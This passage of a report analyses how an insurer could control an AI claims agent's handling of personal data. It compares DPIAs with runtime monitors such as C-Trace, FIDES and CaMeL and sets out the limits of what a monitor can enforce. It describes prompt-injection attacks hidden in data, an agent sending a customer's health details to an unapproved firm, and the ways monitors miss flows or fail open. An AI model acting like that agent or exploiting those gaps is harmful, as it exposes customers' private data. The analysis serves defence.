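PrivacyFlow's matrix fits this better than a budget does, because it never allows usefulness to justify a high risk to someone else. But PrivacyFlow describes consulting the user as "informed consent", and the data may be about someone other than the user. At the insurer, the user would be a claims handler, who can approve an email on the company's behalf but cannot consent on the husband's behalf to sharing his medical history.

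### Who accepts the recalculated risk?

A responsible official has to accept the remaining risk before processing begins. Rushby calls certification "ultimately a human judgement", even when software supplies some of the evidence. Conditional certificates fit this need for human judgement well because an expert approves every mode, and the software only determines which one applies.

A risk budget gives the official less control. If the official approves a limit of 0.1, an engineer could later change a sensitivity label from 4 to 2 and let through emails that the software used to stop, without changing the limit. The official should therefore approve the labels, policies and thresholds together, and the insurer should treat a change to any of them as a change to a safeguard that may require a review of the DPIA.

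With PrivacyFlow, an official could approve the matrix in advance, but the model rates the risk for each email as moderate or high. No person has accepted that rating unless the model refers it to someone. The insurer remains legally responsible, but it would be hard to say which employee decided to take the risk. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) raises a more general doubt with a theorem that, in groups of people and agents, rules for individual agents are no longer sufficient for accountability beyond a certain threshold.

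A cautious arrangement would let the software reduce the agent's freedom but never extend it beyond what the official approved. The agent would lose the right to send replies by itself if the calculated risk rises. It could regain that right when the risk falls, but it could not start writing to new firms. The insurer could also require a report to the official if the agent is limited to drafting replies on more than, say, 20% of claims in a week, because that might mean the original assessment no longer fits the claims coming in.

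### What if the judge is itself a language model?

Kaptein and colleagues exclude language models from their policy functions because the same action could then get a different verdict on another run. They allow an agent to evaluate another agent, but they treat that evaluation as a step in the path that the policies must check like any other. But a fixed rule, like the earlier filter for medical terms, can miss health information that a language model would probably recognise.

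On matched tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow's reasoning prevented 382 leaks but introduced 57 new ones. Of 200 remaining failures that Staab and colleagues traced, 90% began in triage or planning. If the model wrongly classifies a medical detail as necessary at the start, the later phases seldom correct the error. The final model can also depart from an approved plan, because no software enforces the list of permitted data.

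Staab and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge that detected leaks and as the simulated user, in test environments that Gemini models had generated. When they examined 91 cases from another benchmark that the judge had counted as privacy failures, they blamed the agent for only 47. The rest included errors in the test cases, errors by the judge and ambiguous situations. The comparison between agents with and without PrivacyFlow is still informative because the same judge assessed both, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The main tests included no attackers, so they do not show what happens when a planted instruction reaches the planner.

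Using a second copy of a model to check the first may add less protection than it seems to. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored them with fixed rules. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did. If an agent and its checker each failed on 1% of claims with that same overlap, both would fail on about 95 claims in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

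The experiment did not test privacy judges, and a checker with different instructions may miss different things. Its results are still a good reason not to multiply the agent's and the checker's failure rates in a DPIA. Joint failures became less common when the second agent's model was replaced, but also changing the vendor brought no clear further benefit. The insurer could therefore use another model from its existing host as the checker, and should measure on its own test claims how often the agent and the checker miss the same leak.

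## What can runtime monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Two language models may make the same mistakes, so the insurer could use a different kind of checker, such as a runtime monitor. This is software outside the model that checks each action against fixed rules and can allow, alter or block it. The insurer already needs one to enforce its tool allowlist and its closed list of recipients. Some researchers have written parts of the GDPR as rules that a monitor can check.

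### How C-Trace works

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents a monitor called C-Trace. It intercepts every message and tool call and records the task as a trace, a series of events. Each event is a user message, an agent message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure request.

C-Trace labels each event with C(e), the set of data categories it contains, such as an address or health data, and Π(e), the set of purposes it serves. A program called an extractor finds the categories in the text. The purposes come mainly from a table in which the organisation has assigned each tool to a purpose. The organisation also lists its declared purposes and the data necessary for each.

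The monitor then applies four rules. The one for data minimisation is

eᵢ is a tool call ⇒ C(eᵢ) ⊆ necessary(Π(eᵢ)).

Every category of data in a tool call must be on the list for at least one of the call's purposes. The rule for erasure is

eᵢ = Erasure(s) and j > i ⇒ eⱼ does not disclose s.

After a person asks the organisation to delete their data, no event may contain their identifier. The purpose limitation rule requires every purpose in Π(e) to be on the declared list. The consent rule requires an earlier consent event for the same purpose, unless the organisation has marked that purpose as a legitimate interest, a legal basis that doesn't need consent. Only the organisation's own consent system can create a consent event, so a customer's claim to have agreed yesterday does not satisfy the rule.

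C-Trace lets an event through if it breaks no rule. Otherwise, it blocks the event, or removes the unnecessary data and checks again. Checking the rules takes a few millionths of a second per event, so it would not noticeably delay a claims email.

### The stairlift case under the four rules

Suppose the insurer declares claims handling as its only purpose and lists names, addresses, telephone numbers, policy numbers and damage reports as necessary for it. The insurer also has to extend the consent rule's exemption, because it handles claims under its contract with the policyholder. C-Trace would then treat the second run as follows.

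| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web using the street and "patient home from hospital" | Blocked, if the extractor recognises health data | Health data are not on the list |
| Open the notes on past claims | Allowed | The request contains only a policy number |
| Email the stairlift firm about the stroke | Blocked or shortened | Health data are not on the list |
| Email the firm only the address and the make of the lift | Allowed | The address is on the list |
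| Book the ceiling repair | Allowed | All the data are on the list |

C-Trace would stop the most harmful message but let the agent open the old notes, because the minimisation rule covers what a tool call contains, not what the tool returns. The insurer would still need a database tool that returns less data.

The shorter email to the firm is a bigger problem. None of the four rules mentions recipients, so C-Trace could remove the stroke from the message and then send the couple's address to a company outside the permitted range. The insurer could fix this with a fifth rule:

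eᵢ sends data outside ⇒ recipient(eᵢ) ∈ approved(task).

The search query depends on the extractor, which may miss implied information, as the earlier filter for medical terms did. According to *ToolMinimize* (2026), common detectors do not treat the name of the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering as personal data, although it may reveal a patient's illness.

The erasure rule has a similar weakness. If the husband asked the insurer to delete his data, C-Trace could block a later email containing his name but might allow one that calls him "the resident". C-Trace also monitors one session at a time, so the insurer would have to load earlier erasure requests into each new task.

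### Results with correct and incorrect labels

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline's customer service agent, a medical records agent and a bank's onboarding agent. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, with instructions not to refuse requests. They tested each agent on 400 dialogues designed to induce violations, 100 for each rule. In some, the user falsely claimed to have consented or asked the agent to collect unnecessary details. Another 100 dialogues per agent were legitimate.

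Without a monitor, the shopping and banking agents broke the consent rule in every dialogue designed to make them do so. A simple filter for sensitive categories did not help with consent. It also blocked at least 98% of the bank's legitimate dialogues, because a bank has to collect identity documents. Presidio, Microsoft's personal data detector, blocked at most 2% of legitimate dialogues but let nearly all the consent violations through, because it keeps no record of whether the customer agreed earlier.

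With correct labels, C-Trace stopped every violation and blocked no legitimate dialogue. This mostly checks the program's logic, because a monitor with correct labels catches every breach of its own rules by design. Two more useful experiments corrupted the labels. Removing category labels at random caused the monitor to miss violations, while adding wrong labels caused false alarms.

| Agent | Violations missed with 10% of labels missing | Legitimate dialogues flagged with 10% surplus labels | Violations missed at 50% | Legitimate dialogues flagged at 50% |
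|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0–5% | 16% | 0–38% | 54% |
| Airline | 0–7% | 8% | 0–37% | 36% |
| Medical records | 0–12% | 2% | 0–48% | 34% |
| Banking | 0–10% | 0% | 0–60% | 0% |

The ranges cover the four rules. Wherever a range includes zero, purpose limitation is one of the rules that scored zero. It did well because the experiment never corrupted the purpose labels. The bank had no false alarms, probably because its list of necessary data is long, so a surplus label rarely falls outside it. An organisation could reduce false alarms by approving more data, without improving privacy.

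### What the rates mean at 50,000 tasks a month

The 12% is a share of the dialogues in which the agent would have committed a violation, and the 16% is a share of legitimate dialogues. To convert either figure into a share of all tasks, a company also has to know how often its agent would commit a violation.

Suppose an agent handles 50,000 tasks a month and would commit a violation in one task in 2,000. The monitor would miss up to 3 of the 25 violations and flag up to 7,996 of the 49,975 legitimate tasks. At those upper limits, about one alarm in 365 would be genuine, and staff would spend about 267 hours a month checking alarms at two minutes each. If 1% of tasks involved a violation, the monitor would miss up to 60 of the 500 violations, and about one alarm in 19 would be genuine.

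This calculation combines the worst results from two agents and two separate experiments, so a real monitor could do much better. The medical agent's rate would give about 1,000 false alarms. But even if a monitor raises no false alarms in 100 legitimate dialogues, its true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 1,500 false alarms a month.

A real extractor's mistakes would also be less random than the simulated ones. An extractor that cannot recognise an illness from a description of someone's difficulty with stairs will probably miss it every time. The insurer should test its extractor on its own claims emails, and set the monitor to block a message when the label is uncertain and the possible harm is serious.

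The rules may also differ from the law. Kahani and colleagues wrote them in three programming languages, and the three versions agreed on every trace they compared, so the software follows the formulas. But when a language model judged 251 of the violations from the text of the GDPR, it agreed with the test 88% of the time overall and only 71% on consent.

### Labels that stay with the data

C-Trace labels each message based on its wording. Information-flow control labels data when they enter the system and passes the label on to everything produced from them. If the agent wrote "cannot manage the stairs" after reading the notes on the stroke, the sentence would carry the notes' label even though it contains no medical term.

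Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES. One of its labels lists who may read the data, and another states whether the data come from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. For example, suppose claims staff, the policyholder and the booking company may read an address, but only claims staff may read the old notes. Then

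{staff, policyholder, booking company} ∩ {staff} = {staff}.

Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents, and an important action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it.

Software usually cannot tell which words in a model's input affected which words in its output, so FIDES gives the output the labels of everything the model has read. After the agent opened the old notes, its messages carried the notes' labels, and it could no longer confirm a Wednesday appointment to the policyholder. This problem, called label creep, also affected the exfiltration rule in Policies on Paths.

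FIDES reduces label creep by hiding data from the model that plans the task. When a tool returns restricted data, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variable and answer a question about it. The software can limit the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. If the second model chooses the make of the stairlift from a list of 30, its answer carries at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, too little to include a medical history. The insurer could then declassify the answer, which means allowing it to leave the company even though it came from confidential notes.

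### Planning before reading

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that one model writes a short program for the whole task using only the trusted request and tool descriptions. A second model, again without tools, processes the untrusted data while the program runs. This data can affect which branch the program takes but cannot add a step. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also records the sources and permitted readers of each value and checks them at every tool call.

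The insurer would have to treat a customer's email as untrusted, so the planning model would write its program before anyone had read the claim. The program might book a repair for water damage and send anything unusual to staff. The agent could not decide halfway through to write to a stairlift firm. That would make it less helpful, but the insurer could check every step against the permitted range before the task began.

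### How many tasks do these systems still complete?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Without checks, 152 attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded. With label checks, none did, but the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks.

| Tasks completed, using GPT-4o | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
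|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four groups fell from 84% to 42% for the ordinary agent with checks, and to 50% for FIDES. Some failures were by design, such as refusing to make a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file. Others happened because the model mixed up variable names. A better model helped, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

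The loss in task performance has shrunk with newer models but not disappeared. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger gap on a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, where CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

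These experiments mainly tested attacks, not whether an agent shares too much on its own. Costa and colleagues hid untrusted data in variables but did not hide data just because it was confidential. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no rules about who could receive which data. The insurer would need such rules, and the agent might complete fewer tasks under them.

### What happens with several agents?

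Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole group. One agent may correctly treat a database entry as untrusted and then include it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the request as a trusted instruction, so a command hidden in the database can change what the second agent does. They solved this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels still attached. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without protection to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with the separate channels.

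The insurer might reduce label creep by dividing the work among more agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this, without a language model, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They counted how many tool calls ended up with a high-sensitivity label, since a monitor may block those calls. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the number. Adding agents and letting them communicate directly also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor then grows quickly, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for 20.

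Even the best arrangement could not prevent label creep, so somebody has to decide when to remove a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that humans could authorise some of these removals. When the insurer releases the make of a lift from a confidential file, it is deciding what to disclose, so the official who approves the DPIA should also approve the rule for such releases.

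### Flows that the labels miss

FIDES guarantees only that restricted data do not pass directly into a message that the wrong person can read. It does not cover what someone could learn from the agent's choice of actions or their timing. If the agent contacts a stairlift firm only when a resident cannot climb stairs, the contact itself reveals this, even if the message contains only a reference number. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that data can cause harm by influencing an agent's actions without appearing in them.

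*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for finding such influences after a task has ended. It looks for three kinds of flow: data that the agent paraphrased, data that changed a decision, and data that the agent stored in memory and used in a later session. To test for an influence, it replaces the suspect data with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have taken the action.

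On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Its score combining these two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the three kinds of flow that their tool looks for, which probably favours NeuroTaint. The tool also needs a complete log, so it can run only after any email has been sent. The insurer could use it to improve its rules but not to stop the first disclosure.

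### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Better software would solve some of these problems, but it would not remove the limits described in Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A monitor works only from the steps a program has taken so far, not from what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that, if broken, are broken at a definite point in a run, whatever happens afterwards. Examples include a rule against sending a message after reading a file, C-Trace's minimisation and erasure rules, and a closed list of recipients.

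An insurer's duty to delete data within 30 days is a safety property, meaning that any breach becomes definite at some point, in this case on day 31. A duty to delete data "eventually" is not a safety property, because the insurer could always still comply later. Even when a monitor can detect a breach, it can't always prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes events that a monitor can control, such as the sending of an email, from those it can only observe, such as the passing of a deadline.

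Some privacy rules do not concern single runs at all. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, discuss rules that apply to a system's whole set of possible runs. One is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. In simplified form, for any two runs t and t′,

same public inputs in t and t′ ⇒ same visible outputs in t and t′.

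Suppose two households report identical leaks, and the old notes mention a stroke in only one of them. The agent books that household's repair for Wednesday and the other's for Friday. Each booking contains only permitted data, so neither breaks a rule by itself. But someone at the booking company who knows how the agent sets priorities may be able to infer the illness from the difference in dates.

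The insurer could look for this by running the same claim with and without the note. An agent can also choose different days by chance, so the insurer would have to repeat both versions several times. This is practical for a sample of test claims but much less so for every live claim.

Schneider points out that a monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that also prevents the unwanted flow. The insurer could block all outside messages once the agent has opened the old notes. The notes could then not affect any later message, but the agent could not send harmless replies either. Systems like FIDES make a similar trade-off when they label everything a model writes after reading confidential data, which is partly why they complete fewer tasks.

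Another example from Clarkson and Schneider applies to the earlier problem of drift. A limit on average response time over all runs can be exceeded even though no single response is clearly at fault. The agent's use of old notes can likewise grow without any single use being clearly at fault. The insurer's count of requests would show the increase, but not which requests were unnecessary.

### Can a monitor recognise a purpose?

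C-Trace treats everything the agent does with a claims tool as claims handling, unless the request names another purpose. This shortcut is common, and *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) criticises earlier systems for treating purposes as names without meaning.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing argue in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) that an action's purpose depends on the plan behind it. In their example, a hospital physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician also owns. The transmission looks the same whether it is for treatment or for profit. To tell which, an auditor would have to ask whether the practice's test was relevant, whether the patient benefited and whether there was a better option.

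They propose that an action serves a purpose only if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. They also exclude redundant actions, which the person could have left out and still achieved the purpose just as well. This works well for the stairlift email. The firm could have repaired the lift without knowing about the stroke, so mentioning it was redundant and did not serve the purpose of arranging a repair.

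But to reach that conclusion, the insurer has to know what would have happened without the disclosure, which the log of one run does not record. Tschantz and colleagues therefore focus on audits after the event, when a trusted auditor has more context. A monitor could still help by selecting the emails that most need an audit.

### Necessity and proportionality

C-Trace's minimisation rule depends on a list of necessary data written beforehand. The list for the medical records agent permits health data, a date of birth, an email address and an order number for any treatment task. A nurse who only wants to confirm an appointment may not need all of this data, but the monitor would still allow it.

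The insurer could write narrower purposes, with a shorter list of data for each. *SkillScope* (2026) tries to be more precise by checking whether each action in a skill, a reusable package of instructions and code for agents, is necessary for the user's current task. However fine the distinctions, a person or a model has to judge what the task requires, and the monitor can only apply that judgement.

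Proportionality is even harder to write as a rule. The insurer has to decide whether faster repairs justify letting an agent read thousands of customers' emails, and no single tool call shows whether they do. A monitor can record the decision and enforce its conditions, but if the insurer wrongly listed health data as necessary for claims, C-Trace would let the email about the stroke through and log it as compliant. Kahani and colleagues therefore leave DPIAs outside the scope of their monitor.

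### What happens outside the monitor's reach?

The insurer's monitor cannot stop an employee at the stairlift firm from forwarding an email the firm has already received. In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie recommends that a request to delete data should also reach the agent's memory, partner companies' tools and backups. The system should issue a receipt only after each of them has confirmed the deletion. The insurer could require this in its contracts with approved repairers, but it had no contract with the stairlift firm and could only ask it to delete the data.

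A monitor also checks only the channels that pass through it. If the booking company sends data on to a subcontractor, the insurer's log will show only the first transfer. The log will also record a call to a tool but not any internet connections that the tool's own code makes. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey, warns that third-party plugins and skills can give agents access to data that the user never reviewed. It concludes that nobody can yet guarantee that a privacy policy is enforced across an agent's whole workflow.

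The insurer can reduce this risk by blocking all network traffic that does not pass through the monitor. It also has to decide what happens when the monitor breaks down. Navaie notes that the monitor can fail closed, which stops legitimate work, or fail open, which lets violations through. For claims emails, the insurer could stop all outgoing messages and have staff take over until the monitor works again. Like Kaptein and colleagues, Navaie suggests running new rules without enforcement at first, but adds a stage in which the monitor enforces them on only a small share of tasks.

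### The monitor's log needs assessment too

C-Trace keeps an audit record of every event, including the ones it blocks. If it stops the agent from telling a repair firm about the husband's stroke, the log may still contain the message, which would leave the insurer with another copy of the health data.

A company that runs 50,000 tasks a month, each with 20 steps, would add a million records to the log every month. Navaie wants each record to include the tool, the data fields, the purpose, the legal basis, the recipient, the region and the decision. The insurer could store only the names of the fields, such as "address" and "health", and not their contents. But a record that the monitor blocked health data on a particular claim would still suggest that someone in that household is ill.

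Leaving out the contents also makes investigations harder. NeuroTaint needs the whole log, including the model's intermediate reasoning, to find paraphrased data and influences on decisions. As a compromise, the insurer could keep full records for a few weeks, give two or three investigators access, and then delete everything except the field names and the decisions. The right period depends on how quickly the insurer reviews its alarms.

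To stop the agent from mentioning the husband again after an erasure request, the monitor has to recognise his name, so the insurer must keep some record of him despite promising to erase his data. It could store a coded version of the name and check new messages against it. The code would still be personal data as long as the insurer could link it to him, but it would reveal less to anyone who obtained the log.

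The insurer should therefore include the monitor in its DPIA as a separate processing operation, stating its purpose, the data it records, how long the data is kept and who may read the log. If an outside company runs the monitor, that company is another recipient, and it may receive messages that the insurer wanted to keep in-house. The agent's permitted range would not cover this flow, because the monitor's software, not the agent, sends the data.

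## Should runtime controls replace the prior assessment?

The insurer now has a DPIA it wrote before launch and a monitor that checks every outgoing message. Keeping both is expensive, so the insurer may wonder whether it could rely on the monitor alone. Some privacy engineers want to move much of compliance from documents into software. Some legal scholars think data protection law itself no longer fits, so better documents and monitors cannot fully solve the problem. Others say the law already requires a company that cannot control its agent to restrict it or not use it.

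### Moving compliance into software

According to Nyitray, in *Privacy governance was not built for agents*, most privacy frameworks assume that an organisation can define its purposes in advance, that it can map its data flows, that it can establish a legal basis before it collects data, and that a human approves decisions at some point. An agent may undermine all four assumptions in a single task.

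In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Navaie describes a user who asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a Dr Rossi. The agent sends the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service and uses a translation service outside the European Economic Area for one Italian phrase. It finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes and adds the label "endocrinology" in the mailbox. When it finds a clash with a union meeting, it has a plugin negotiate a new time with the people attending. Each step helps arrange the appointment, but a DPIA for "managing calendars" would probably not mention any of them.

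Navaie wants software to intervene when an agent widens its goal, record every run, limit how long each kind of memory lasts, and track whether an outside service is acting as a processor or a controller. In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie also describes a gate for outgoing data that looks up a rule for the purpose and destination of each call, and blocks the call if there is none. For example, an AI agent booking travel may send a hotel service the city, dates and room type, but the gate removes a passport number and blocks calls to hotel services outside the EU.

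The insurer's gate would have a rule for the booking service but none for the stairlift firm, so it would have blocked the email about the stroke even if nobody had foreseen an email to such a firm. The best argument for runtime controls is that a DPIA alone could not have blocked that email.

However, somebody has to write the rules, and the insurer's rules would be the nine decisions in its table, put in another format without the reasons. Technical settings need judgement too. Navaie suggests storing recent approvals by purpose and destination to save time. If the insurer did this without also checking the data fields, its approval of a booking with a damage code might let through a later booking with a medical note. The gate would also miss the "endocrinology" label, because the label never leaves the mailbox.

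Navaie does not propose abolishing DPIAs. He writes that paper controls and periodic audits "cannot carry the load alone", keeps tests before deployment, and refers developers to WP 248 to decide when they need a DPIA. An insurer that relied only on its runtime monitor would go much further than he recommends.

### Is the law itself out of date?

In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (September 2026, first published in August in the National Law Review), Mark Fenwick, Paulius Jurcys and Timo Minssen argue that the GDPR requires a controller to state its purpose when it collects data, but an agent with an open-ended goal decides for itself how to pursue it. A web-crawling agent told to "map regional market sentiment" chooses which forums to read as it goes, so the company cannot know beforehand whether the agent will collect personal data. Another agent might start by counting someone's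 steps and end up inferring burnout or a heart condition.

Fenwick and colleagues add that an agent cannot pause mid-task to check whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. They also argue that the distinction between personal and non-personal data no longer holds when agents combine harmless-looking details, and that rigid data minimisation is no longer feasible if society wants the benefits of agents.

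Some of this overstates the difficulty. A company that does not know whether its crawler will find personal data can assume that it will. The article itself lists inferences from fitness data, so they are foreseeable. An agent can also pause for a human check, as PrivacyFlow does when it consults the user. If 1% of the insurer's claims raised a possible new purpose and each check took 30 minutes, staff would spend 200 hours a year on these checks. If combining data makes more of it personal, the GDPR applies to more of the agent's work. This makes compliance harder but does not leave people unprotected.

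The University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* reports law professor Ana Beduschi's conclusion that agents do not make the GDPR obsolete. She does identify one gap between the law and the technology. If the husband's claim has influenced how an agent handles later ones, deleting his record may not remove that influence. Neither a DPIA nor a monitor can reliably undo it. This is another reason to keep facts about customers out of the agent's lasting memory.

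Fenwick and colleagues' proposals are milder than their diagnosis. Like Navaie, they suggest runtime compliance controls. They also want systems to keep data private by default and process it locally where feasible, which a controller can already choose to do under Article 25 of the GDPR (data protection by design and by default). Their most radical idea is to stop treating people as passive "data subjects" and recognise the value of their data. That might require a new law, but they don't explain what duties it would create or whether it would include something like a DPIA.

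### Is the insurer responsible for whatever the agent chooses?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy from solution autonomy. The insurer sets the goal, and the agent decides how to reach it. A controller decides the purposes and the means, so the insurer might argue that it chose only the purpose and the agent chose the means.

Reed and colleagues reject this argument. The insurer's decision to handle claims with software that picks its own methods was itself a decision about purposes and means, so the agent's later choices count as the insurer's own. Article 5(2) of the GDPR also makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for demonstrating compliance. Beduschi likewise treats agents as tools, however sophisticated. The four British regulators took the same position in their joint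 paper of March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, none of them will accept "my agent did it" as a defence.

Reed and colleagues therefore think that a policy of reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards is not enough. The controller has to use technical restrictions to stop the agent from going beyond what the controller expects. The insurer's open address field does not meet this requirement.

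But the insurer can know who is responsible without knowing which restrictions are sufficient. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the companies that build and adapt the model have much of the necessary knowledge, and that a user may be liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. They want regulators to bring those suppliers into the system, through contracts or direct regulation. Microsoft, one such supplier, funded the research.

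The duty is also not absolute in practice. Regulators often treat an organisation more leniently if it followed their guidance, and find it hard to justify severe penalties for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but not a guarantee. They suggest judging an agent, for now, by whether it performs at least as well as a human would. The insurer's agent fails that test if an ordinary claims handler would have left the stroke out of the stairlift email.

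Holding someone responsible afterwards does little for the husband, because a fine cannot undo the sending of the email. Reed and colleagues themselves think documents are insufficient. They want reviewers to have access to logs while the agent is working, and possibly the authority to suspend it. Their position is fairly close to Navaie's, although they start from liability and he starts from engineering.

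### How closely do the enforcement cases resemble agents?

Reed and colleagues cite several cases to show that regulators already reject autonomy as a defence. The principle is sound, but the cases are less like the insurer's agent than Reed and colleagues suggest.

| Case | What happened | Resemblance to the insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | A chatbot gave inaccurate information about people | Unpredictable text, but no choice of outside recipients |
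| Clearview AI, several countries, 2021–2022 | Software collected and indexed more than three billion images of faces | Automated collection, but the company designed it to do exactly that |
| Dutch tax authority | A scoring system marked benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters | Serious automated decisions, but no choice of tools or recipients |
| Snap, United Kingdom, 2023–2024 | A chatbot answered users, including teenagers | Free text sent to known companies |
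| H&M, Germany, 2020 | Managers kept notes on employees' private lives | None, because people made the notes |

Reed and colleagues say that, in the Italian case, ChatGPT was autonomously deciding to include personal data in its answers. The Italian authority, Garante Privacy, summarises the case differently in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), listing inaccurate personal data and the lack of any age check among the grounds for the emergency order of March 2023. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy.

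The Italian authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish authority should have taken over the case because OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. Its annulment left very little case law on chatbots, let alone agents.

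The Dutch case comes closest to testing the defence. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and the Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument. However, the document they cite for this appears to be the data protection authority's advice on legislation to compensate victims, not an enforcement decision.

The Snap and H&M cases, which they also cite, do not support their stronger claim that deploying an AI system without technical restrictions has already been held to breach a controller's duty. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) found that Snap's fifth DPIA complied with Article 35, and the ICO issued no enforcement notice. In the H&M case, team leaders interviewed staff after holidays and sick leave and recorded details such as diagnoses and family problems. The official account,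 the EDPB's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), does not mention AI.

The insurer should still expect to be responsible for its agent, because the argument from Article 5(2) does not depend on these cases. However, the insurer cannot tell from the cases how a regulator would judge an agent that stayed within its permissions but chose a harmful recipient.

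### Does careful monitoring create evidence against the insurer?

A detailed log helps a company correct its agent, but it also helps a regulator prove what the agent did wrong. Reed and colleagues warn that this gives companies a reason to monitor very little, because they can then plausibly say they did not know about a problem, whereas a company that monitors carefully has to act on what it finds. One discovery may also expose a company under several laws. If a bank finds bias while monitoring a system for its financial regulator, the same record could be evidence of a breach of the GDPR and the AI Act.

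The ICO provisionally found that Snap's early DPIAs had not described the sensitive data that users shared with its chatbot, My AI. As evidence that the chatbot processed data about ethnic origin and sexual orientation, the ICO cited Snap's daily log of problems with the chatbot's answers.

H&M's records were much more damaging. The authority obtained about 60 gigabytes of them and used witnesses to confirm the practices they documented. But it learned of the records only from press reports, after a configuration error made them accessible to the whole company for several hours in October 2019. Without that error, the company might not have been caught, so a cynical manager could conclude that keeping no records is safer.

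Not knowing where an agent sent data is also a legal risk, because the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance. Osborne Clarke, a law firm commenting on the Spanish guidance, says a company that cannot reconstruct where data travelled will find it difficult to justify its compliance with minimisation or purpose limitation. The ICO's enforcement policy also gives credit to organisations that report their own problems. These reasons carry less weight with a company that expects never to be caught than with one already under investigation.

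The insurer can reduce the temptation by settling the question before launch, when there are no embarrassing records. Its DPIA must describe the monitor's log anyway, and can also name who must review it. If a manager later switches off the log, the insurer will have to explain why it departed from its own approved safeguards.

### What can only one of them do?

Some tasks belong clearly to the DPIA or to the runtime controls, while a few need both.

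| Task | Prior assessment | Runtime controls |
|---|---|---|
| Decide not to use an agent | Yes | Can only stop an agent that is already running |
| Consult affected people and the authority | Yes | Can ask someone to approve a single action |
| Choose a less intrusive design | Yes | Enforce the design that people chose |
| Prevent an irreversible disclosure | By removing a tool, a recipient or access to data | By blocking a message, if the rules and labels are right |
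| Apply an objection that a customer made this morning | No | Yes |
| Show where one person's data went | Only the expected categories of recipients | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Count how often the agent tries to leave its range | Only an estimate from tests | Yes, for attempts that the monitor recognises |

A monitor can shut down the agent only after the agent starts running, and by then the model's host has received at least one customer's email. Preventing that requires a decision before launch, for example if the insurer concludes that its old web form is good enough.

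Consultation also has to come early to be useful. A charity that supports victims of domestic abuse might warn the insurer about separated couples in the first meeting, which could keep the insurer from learning of the danger only after a disclosure. PrivacyFlow lets a user decide whether to send one email, but not whether the agent should be handling the husband's data at all.

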